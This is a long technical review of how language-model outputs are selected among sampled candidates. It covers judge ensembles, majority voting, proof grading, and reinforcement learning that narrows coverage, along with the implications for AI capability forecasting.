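Weaver, the system introduced by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Some are much more accurate than others, so a simple average gives too much influence to the weak ones. Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy mainly from how often the judges agree. It first turns every score into an acceptance or a rejection. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, and suppose that judge i accepts correct answers with probability tᵢ and wrong ones with probability fᵢ. If the judges' errors are independent, the covariance of two verdicts is

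$$\mathrm{Cov}(S_i,S_j)=\pi(1-\pi)(t_i-f_i)(t_j-f_j)$$

Two good judges agree often because both track the truth, while a judge that guesses agrees with the others only by chance. With three judges, there are three covariances and three unknown differences, so

$$(t_1-f_1)^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S_1,S_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(S_1,S_3)}{\pi(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Cov}(S_2,S_3)}$$

The rate at which each judge accepts answers then determines tᵢ and fᵢ separately. Weaver fits all the judges at once and returns the candidate with the highest estimated probability of being correct. The method requires most judges to be better than chance. It also overestimates the accuracy of judges that make the same errors, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy.

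These are the results with 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
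| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed 79% of the gap between voting and coverage, far more than any of the new selection rules did on average. This is the strongest evidence here that better judging can raise the limit. But the result depends on a few labelled answers, which Weaver uses to estimate π and to set the score that counts as an acceptance. With a fixed threshold instead, average accuracy was 79.0%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 52.0%. Discarding uninformative judges mattered about as much, since keeping all of them gave an average of 79.4%.

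The gap was also much harder to close with a weaker solver. With Llama 3.1 8B and judges of about the same size, Weaver raised accuracy from 57.2% to 70.0%, still well below the coverage of 97.4%. Some of that coverage comes from guessing, because three of the four tests are multiple-choice. The team reports that Weaver struggled on olympiad problems, where few of the candidates were correct.

The full system used about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) per question. The paper's figures suggest that writing the 100 candidates took about one exaFLOP and judging them took the rest. To reduce the computation, the team trained a judge with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. On GPQA Diamond, this judge kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and added less than 1% to the computation used to write the candidates. It was trained on 80% of the data from the same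 test, so the result doesn't show that it would work on other kinds of question.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Many comparisons give voting and judging the same number of candidates, which understates how much computation judging takes. A judge that writes out its reasoning produces another long text for every check. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that N candidates with M checks each require N(1 + M) long texts. Eight candidates with 32 checks each therefore require 264 texts, and the same computation could produce 264 candidates for voting if the texts are of similar length.

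*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared majority voting with a judge trained to write out its checks, at equal amounts of computation, and found that extra votes were the better use of a small amount. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with 32 checks per candidate. The judge needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

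A reward model that reads each candidate once and gives a score needs much less computation, but it can still account for most of the total if it is larger than the solver. In one configuration, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* pairs a solver of 1.5 billion parameters with two judges of 7 billion each. Even if the judges share most of their layers, and so count as 8 billion parameters together instead of 14 billion, judging takes 84% of the computation. This saving is an estimate, because the implementation ran the judges separately.

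### Grading proofs

A good judge matters most for proofs, since voting can't choose among them and most have no formal version that a proof checker could verify. People also find it hard to grade proofs consistently. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts graded proofs by three reasoning models from 0 to 7. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

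*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models had a correlation with human marks of 0.96 on basic olympiad problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. On the advanced problems, the correlation fell to 0.87 for a larger set of 170 internal models. These correlations are better evidence that the grader can rank models than that it can choose the best proof. Errors in marking individual proofs partly cancel in a model's average, but choosing between proofs of the same problem depends on the individual marks. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checks when individual marks matter.

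Model judges tend to grade too generously. *QEDBench* (2026) found this on university-level proofs, and also tested whether judges favour solvers from their own model family. After adjusting for proof quality and the judge's strictness, the largest such effect was 0.03 points, for Google's Gemini models, which is small compared with the general inflation. Using a judge from another company would therefore leave most of the inflation in place.

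*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight judges match frontier judges at deciding whether a proof passes, for 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous verdict made acceptances more reliable, while a majority verdict recognised more of the correct proofs. Suppose each of three independent verdicts accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones. A majority vote then accepts 97% of correct proofs and 22% of wrong ones, while a unanimous vote accepts 73% and 3%. Unanimity suits a system that can keep sampling, because a unanimous acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 27, compared with 4.5 for a majority. Combining verdicts would help less if they shared errors.

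### Writing a new answer instead of choosing one

A model that reads the candidates and writes its own answer isn't limited by coverage, because it can combine correct parts of several attempts or reach an answer that none of them contains. But it can also replace a correct answer with a new mistake.

*The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters to merge candidate answers. The model beat majority voting and reward-model selection, including on candidates from a stronger 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The reward models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, often did worse than voting when the answers came from reasoning models, but better when they came from a weaker model that answered without long reasoning. An existing reward model may therefore stop helping as the models producing the answers improve. Merging requires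 reading the candidates and generating one more long text, which takes far less computation than checking each candidate dozens of times.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how often replacing the majority's answer corrects an error and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The study used 150 questions from five mathematics competitions held in 2025 and 2026, and three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. With 16 answers per question, majority voting was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was correct 87.7% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore add 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was available only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so no judge could have fixed most of these errors by choosing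 among the 16 answers.

The team then collected eight further answers and overrode the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. These answers came from more reasoning by the same model, from programs the model wrote and the system ran, or from a second model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each row for a second model averages the results from three pairs of models.

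| Source of the eight answers | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate second model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate second model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Programs corrected more errors than they introduced at every threshold. At a threshold of five of eight, they corrected 2.8 answers per 100 cases and spoiled 0.7. At six of eight, they corrected 2.6 and spoiled none. Sampling eight additional ordinary answers from the same model took roughly similar effort but gained at most 0.7 points, so more sampling alone doesn't explain the benefit.

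The difference seems to come from shared errors. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight further answers repeated the same wrong answer in 31% of cases, compared with 11% for programs. The main weakness of programs was that many produced no usable result. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B, running the programs added 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output never changed the vote. However, running the programs changed the vote on only five questions in that test. A program that runs correctly can also still solve the wrong problem.

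Ma and Zhang also tested judges that could choose only among the five most common answers. When each model judged its own answers and the rule required unanimous verdicts, accuracy rose by 0.1 points. A much larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, raised R1-8B's accuracy by 4.9 points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 on the development questions.

Adding a more accurate second model gave the largest gains, but anyone who has that model could use it alone. R1-8B scored 69.6% with 16 votes, and letting eight answers from Qwen3-30B override it raised the score to 83.6%. A plain vote among those same eight answers scored 84.0% without using R1-8B. The best combination of the two stronger models, GPT-OSS-20B with Qwen3-30B as the second model, scored 1.8 points more than Qwen3-30B alone with 16 votes, but the confidence interval ran from −0.7 to +4.4. The experiment doesn't show that combining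 models beats using the stronger model alone, though with 150 questions it could easily have missed a gain of a point or two.

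## How far training takes over the gains of selection

Selecting among candidates requires new samples and checks for every question. Developers can instead train the next model with the judge that selects answers, so that it gives in one sample what its predecessor needed many samples and a judge to find. In mathematics and programming, this training already provides a large part of the gains of selection. It may also make some rare correct answers harder to find, which matters to anyone who draws many samples and has a good verifier.

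### Training on the answers a judge accepts

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. On the invented question B, the model is right 30% of the time, so out of 100 candidates the verifier accepts 30 correct ones and 7 wrong ones. If a developer trains the model until it reproduces exactly this mix, a single sample is right 81% of the time (30 out of 37). Resampling with the same verifier would be just as accurate, but it would require generating and checking an average of 2.7 samples every time someone asked the question.

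| Question | One sample, before training | One sample, after training | Samples needed by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 94% | 1.6 |
| B | 30% | 81% | 2.7 |
| C | 1% | 9% | 9.2 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Average | 23% | 46% | |

If the verifier accepts all wrong answers to B equally often, training reduces the share of the most common one from 45% to 12%, and majority voting on B converges on the correct answer. Training can therefore raise the accuracy that majority voting converges to, which extra votes cannot do. Training doesn't help with D, where there are no correct answers for the verifier to accept, and the model also learns to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

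In one step of training its reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from a partly trained model, kept the correct ones and used about 600,000 of them as training data (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

Reinforcement learning repeats sampling and checking throughout training. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each training question several times, often eight. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it ends up with a value of +2.65 and each wrong answer with −0.38. The update makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, and the next samples come from the updated model.

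The judge is needed only during training, and what the model learns can carry over to questions that nobody can check. But it may not carry over, whereas a verifier applied to a new question checks the actual answer.

### Distilling best-of-n

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another model or of a procedure that uses more compute. To distil best-of-n, a developer draws n candidates for each training question, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the model on these answers. If the model imitated them perfectly, one sample from it would be as good on average as the highest-scoring of n candidates from the original model.

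Repeatedly training a model to imitate its own best-of-4 answers multiplies the effective number of samples. The highest-scoring of four draws from a model that already imitates best-of-4 is equivalent to the best of 16 draws from the original model. After five rounds, a single sample would match best-of-1,024 from the original model, although no round used more than four candidates per question. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method based on this property.

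The reward model's errors accumulate in the same way. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, best-of-n gave the highest quality at about 20 candidates. Two rounds of distilling best-of-4 would bring the model to the equivalent of 16 candidates, and a third would bring it to the equivalent of 64, where quality is already falling. This overoptimization would be easy to miss because the developer would have sampled only four candidates per prompt in each round.

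### How training can lose rare correct answers

In the ideal calculation, training raised the success rate on C from 1% to 9%, but real training uses only a few answers to each question. With eight answers per group, 92.3% of the groups for C contain no correct answer, compared with 5.8% for B. When all eight answers are wrong, GRPO gives each a value of zero, so the group provides no direct signal.

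*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that training on other questions can make the model more confident in its usual answers, until it no longer produces rare correct answers. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the kind of training described here.) Suppose training improves A and B as in the table but lowers C's success rate to zero. Average single-sample accuracy nearly doubles, from 23% to 44%. But coverage with 100 samples falls from 66% to 50%, and the original model has higher coverage with eight or more samples.

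### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared real models before and after such reinforcement learning. They started with base models for mathematics, and with models already trained to follow instructions or to reason for programming and visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems with one sample each, but the starting models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

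In a controlled experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. Coverage here is for 256 samples:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, one sample | Omni-MATH, coverage | MATH500, one sample | MATH500, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
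| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps, training had closed 31% of the gap between the base model's single-sample accuracy and its coverage on Omni-MATH, and 68% of the gap on MATH500. These shares are only a rough measure of how much training has captured of the gains possible through selection. Some of the coverage comes from answers that are correct by luck, and some of the single-sample gain probably comes from better formatting, since the base model often formatted its answers badly.

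Coverage fell mainly in the later steps, while single-sample accuracy on both tests hardly improved. The loss did not occur with every training algorithm. Of the six the team compared, three finished 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model's coverage on the Omni-MATH test, though these differences are too small to mean much.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce every line of reasoning the trained model uses. Their evidence supports a large overlap, but it doesn't show that training never adds anything. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. But in a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model did not. They also argue that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but their evidence for this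 comes from only two problems.

Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not restore the lost coverage. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples tested. This method, called distillation, can supply correct solutions to a question like D, for which the smaller model has none of its own to reinforce.

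### Longer training and checks on the reasoning

One reply is that the experiments stopped too early. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that an earlier project, ProRL, expanded what models could solve by training them for longer, but that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and performance sometimes began to fall. Another option is to sample more answers to each training question. With 500 samples per group instead of eight, 99% of groups for question C would contain a correct answer. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples from eight to 32 improved coverage slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

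Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that coverage is the wrong measure because base models often reach correct answers by faulty reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using CoT-Pass@k, which requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times. The base model again caught up on ordinary coverage, but on CoT-Pass@k the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at up to 1,024 samples.

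The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and on AMC problems, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to training data that contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva includes physics problems and free-form answers.

They also give a theoretical reason why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β, then sound solutions in a large group of samples receive an above-average reward. Their average advantage is proportional to α − β, so the updates favour sound reasoning even though nobody grades the reasoning itself. The proof covers only the training questions and assumes that each group is large enough to contain both kinds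 of solution, so it doesn't rule out losing rare correct answers when groups are too small to include them.

The weak point of this reply is its reliance on models as judges. Taşaltı and colleagues found that other models used as judges missed most planted errors. Wen's team checked some judgments by hand and tried stricter rules for combining verdicts, which makes the AIME result more credible. Yue and colleagues also read solutions to the hardest AIME problems that their 7-billion-parameter models had solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of six problems with the base model and four of six with the trained one. This sample is too small to settle the question, but it shows that base models reach some of their rare correct answers by sound reasoning rather than luck.

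### Evidence from 2026

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes over its training data. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, single-sample accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

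This happens because most of the training is on problems that the model can already solve given many samples. If a model answers a problem correctly once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that 256 samples would almost always include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can raise single-sample accuracy but can hardly raise coverage. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised coverage above the base model's on difficult tests. Those updates only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers.

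The full method gives the most weight to problems with no observed correct answer. On MATH500, GRPO raised single-sample accuracy from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered coverage from 96.2% to 93.0%. The new method reached 75.6% accuracy and 96.6% coverage, so it preserved coverage but scored about two points below GRPO on single-sample accuracy. On AIME 2025, coverage rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems.

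*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* reports that keeping the model close to its base version on problems where no correct answer appears during training improves both measures. However, its figures for the base model and its first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, even though it describes much longer training, so it can't count as independent confirmation.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds that ordinary training raises coverage (pass@k) at 256 samples on some tests and lowers it on others, leaving the average slightly below the base model's. A curriculum designed around the limit of what the model can solve raised coverage more consistently. By contrast, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in single-sample accuracy comes with a loss in pass@k. This claim is too strong for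 whole tests with up to 256 samples, because the curriculum raised both measures on MATH500 and AIME 2025.

Ordinary reinforcement learning thus often lowers coverage when many answers are sampled, but the loss is usually a few percentage points and seems avoidable. These experiments used models with up to 32 billion parameters, and most used 7 billion, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. The loss matters only to users who can recognise a correct answer among hundreds. Someone who takes one sample or a majority vote will nearly always do better with the trained model.

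### Many samples from an ordinary model

In *Think Deep, Think Fast*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether taking many samples could make up for a lack of reasoning training. They took up to 256 samples per question from models without such training, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, and up to 100 from reasoning models, on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. They also tried best-of-n, repeated revision and having several agents propose answers, always using the model as its own judge.

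The ordinary models stayed well behind the reasoning models. The clearest comparison is between Llama-3.3-70B and its version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which have the same size and architecture. No method of sampling or revision made the ordinary version perform as well as the distilled one. Ordinary models were competitive only at very small budgets, where a reasoning model can't finish its reasoning.

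This agrees with the theory of majority voting, but it doesn't show that selection with a good verifier would also fail, because the team deliberately excluded separate judges.

For the reasoning models, majority voting usually matched or beat the more complicated methods. Wang and colleagues also conclude that extra computation adds very little to these models, but that seems too general, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled Llama-70B scored 70.0% on AIME 2024 with one sample and 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 samples. There is better support for the narrower claim that elaborate methods without a separate judge seldom beat a vote.

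### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

A reasoning model's single sample may contain as many tokens as dozens of ordinary answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of this extra length from that of training. He used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, and assumed that its base model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

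Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and read off the score it would get with as many tokens as the base model used. He credited training with the difference between that score and the base model's, and longer answers with the rest of the gain:

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
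| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares come from one model by one company, and Ord had to guess which model was its base. If the base had other improvements, training's share would be even smaller. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They attributed to training everything the model gained with its reasoning mode off, although its answers in that mode were still about twice as long as the base model's.

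A more basic objection is that there would be no gain from length without the training, because the base model had not learned to use 30 times as many tokens productively. Ord acknowledges that training makes the longer reasoning possible. His shares are therefore useful for estimating how much of the gain requires extra tokens for every answer, but they don't show how well the base model would do with more tokens.

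Training saves less computation when the trained model writes longer answers. On the hardest MATH problems, its reasoning chains were up to 30 times as long as the ordinary model's, so the developer has partly replaced many short attempts with one long one. A fair test of selection would give the ordinary model about 30 samples for each answer of that length.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as making answers three times as long. On the charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in training computation raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. The ratio is approximate because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord's comparisons between later models may include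 improvements other than reinforcement learning.

### What selection still adds to reasoning models

Developers have reported that selection still improved accuracy after reasoning training. According to OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of AIME 2024 problems with one sample, 83% with a vote among 64 and 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000. On the same problems, voting among 64 samples raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without first seeing example solutions, from 71.0% to 86.7%. The finished R1 scored 79.8% with one sample, so further training provided a little more than half of the gain that R1-Zero got from voting.

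OpenAI also tested a version of o1 trained for programming on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. Choosing submissions with the public tests, tests written by the model and a scoring model gave 213 points, while choosing at random gave an average of 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Even after training for this kind of task, the model's samples contained much better programs than the selection procedure could find.

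Open models from 2025 differ widely in how much they gain from voting. Komiyama and colleagues found that unlimited voting would add nearly 16 points to GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2025, but only about 4 to that of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. There is little left to gain on easier tests, but more on hard problems. On the easier tiers of FrontierMath, making 32 attempts raised the share of problems that GPT-5 solved at least once by 17 percentage points, though only a judge that recognised the correct answers could deliver that gain.

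Several companies sell modes that reason in parallel. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) says that GPT-5 pro uses parallel computation and reports a score of 88.4% on GPQA Diamond without tools, compared with 85.7% for ordinary GPT-5 with reasoning. GPT-5 pro also reasons for longer, so the 2.7-point difference doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how the system arrives at one answer. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) likewise says only that Grok 4 Heavy considers several hypotheses at once.

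According to *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models, generates many ideas in parallel and can revise or combine them before it answers. Because it can combine ideas, its accuracy could exceed its coverage.

In *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic disclosed a complete selection procedure, though for a benchmark result rather than a product. On SWE-bench Verified, the system made several attempts at each software issue, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the system made, so we don't know how much computation these gains required.

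## One-time or continuing gains in capability forecasts

Selection raised Claude Opus 4's score on SWE-bench Verified by about seven points in 2025. Someone forecasting AI capability has to decide whether to expect selection to add another seven points every year or to add the same seven points to whatever the next model scores alone. The answer depends on how the difference between a model's score with selection and its single-sample score changes over time.

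### Three ways the gain could behave

Let S be the best model's single-sample score in year t, and G the points that selection adds with a sample budget N and a judge J. The score with selection is

$$A(t)=S(t)+G(N_t,J_t)$$

so its yearly growth is the growth of S plus the growth of G.

If G is a fixed step, selection is a one-time gain. Suppose the best single-sample score is 50% in the first year, 60% in the second and 70% in the third, and selection always adds ten points. Scores with selection are then 60%, 70% and 80%, which are higher but rise at the same rate. A forecaster who has single-sample scores for the first two years and a selected score for the third sees 50%, 60% and 80%, and may think the yearly gain has doubled. Extending the last jump gives 100% for the fourth year, when the true figure would be 80% without selection and 90% with it.

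G, the gain from selection, can also grow because N, the number of samples, grows. As prices fall, the same money buys more samples, and G rises until extra samples no longer improve the chosen answers.

Finally, G can grow because judges improve. Suppose that majority voting scores 70% and coverage is 90%. If judges close a fifth of that gap after one year, half after two and four fifths after three, accuracy rises steadily from 74% to 80% to 86%. Better judges can then add at most four more points unless coverage also rises.

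### The next ten points

Suppose each sample costs one cent, and going from 1 sample to 100 raises a score from 60% to 70%. The cost per question then rises from one cent to $1. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in samples adds five percentage points, so reaching 80% would take 10,000 samples and cost $100 per question.

Suppose a developer will spend at most $1 per question, which now buys 100 samples and gives 70% accuracy. If reaching 80% takes 10,000 samples, the developer has to wait until a sample costs a hundredth as much. If prices fall tenfold a year, this takes two years, so selection adds an average of five points a year. But if selection has already reached its plateau at 100 samples, the same price falls make 70% accuracy cheaper to reach without raising accuracy any further.

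Both developers would report the same ten-point gain today. The forecast depends on how fast prices fall and on the shape of the curve beyond 100 samples, which often can't be inferred from results at smaller budgets.

### Expressing the step as training compute

A ten-point gain means different things on different tests. Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023) therefore introduced the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase pre-training compute to match an enhancement's effect on a benchmark score. If choosing among several answers raises the score as much as five times the pre-training compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

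The study surveyed five kinds of enhancement that developers can add after training, including generating several solutions and choosing among them. Typical gains were between 5 and 30. Setting up an enhancement always cost less than 10% of pre-training, and often less than 0.1%. Most enhancements didn't raise the cost of inference, but some raised it by up to about 100 times.

We can convert a compute-equivalent gain into time. If training compute grew fourfold a year, for example, a gain of 5 would equal 1.2 years of growth and a gain of 30 would equal 2.5 years. A developer who adopts the enhancement reaches each level of performance that much earlier. The lead stays the same as long as the gain does, so a constant compute-equivalent gain is a one-time gain.

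Epoch AI expected people to keep discovering and refining enhancements, and recommended that safety policies leave a buffer for them. A regular supply of one-time gains can look like continuous progress. Forecasting it would require evidence on how often people find new methods, which the curve for any single method can't provide. The 2023 figures also come from older models, and developers have since built some of the enhancements into training.

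*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates the exchange rate between training and inference from newer data. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it on a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, but it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views. The best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70% on GPQA Diamond with around 111,300 inference tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either way, training with a tenth of the compute requires more than ten times as many tokens on every use. Most of these tokens probably went into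 longer reasoning, so the rate for drawing more samples could be quite different.

### Limits that move with each model

The argument that selection is a one-time gain has four premises: coverage and the judge limit what selection can add, the gain levels off at small budgets, each further gain requires multiplying the compute, and training comes to provide much of the gain that selection once did.

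One objection to the premise about limits is that newer models can raise them. In 2025, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers had been solved by at least one model in at least one run, and guessed that repeated runs of all those models would solve less than 70%. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on those tiers. Epoch AI has corrected the problem set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the newer model clearly scored well above the old estimate.

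The limit moved because the model changed, which doesn't make selection a continuing gain. G grows only if coverage rises faster than single-sample accuracy from one model to the next.

The best evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic. They compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with dividing the same tokens among ten shorter attempts, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The last column follows from the paper's rank correlations, given that six models make 15 pairs.

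| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Pairs in which the newer model gained less |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 12 of 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 11 of 15 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 11 of 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 10 of 15 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 13 of 15 |

Ten attempts helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On the other three tests, the model works step by step with software tools, and a short attempt may end before it makes useful progress. On all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from the extra attempts. Three of the newest, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the team used only 12 of its problems.

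On these tests, then, the possible gain from selection was shrinking. This may be partly because newer models fail less often, which leaves fewer tasks for extra attempts to solve, and the gain could grow again on a harder test. The comparison also holds total tokens constant, whereas ten full-length attempts would use ten times as many tokens and probably add more. The figures measure coverage, so the gain with a real judge would be smaller than they suggest.

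### Early plateaus and slow returns

Most of the gain from majority voting usually comes from the first few dozen votes. An apparent plateau can also result from how a test is set up, for instance if a system runs out of tokens or time. McFadyen's team therefore gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost doubling an already large budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. In a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token cap.

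These results are good evidence that more inference compute can keep improving performance far beyond common budgets, but weaker evidence about selection among answers. Models used most of the extra tokens to continue the same attempt, and a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct. When the team scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests.

Ruiloba Portilla plotted benchmark scores against tokens used, separately for models released in each half-year. Returns diminished in every period. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores generally peaked at larger token budgets, but the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. However, each point averages the ten best models that used a similar number of tokens, so different models make up different parts of the curve. A drop at high budgets therefore can't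 establish where an individual model stops improving, since it might only mean that some weaker models write a lot.

Even where there is no plateau, there are mathematical reasons to expect slow returns. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for ways to beat the logarithm and mostly finds reasons why it is hard. Suppose that a perfect judge picks the best of N proposals with qualities Q₁ to Q_N, all from the same distribution. For any positive t,

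$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max Q_i]}\le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\max Q_i}\right]\le N\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tQ}\right]$$

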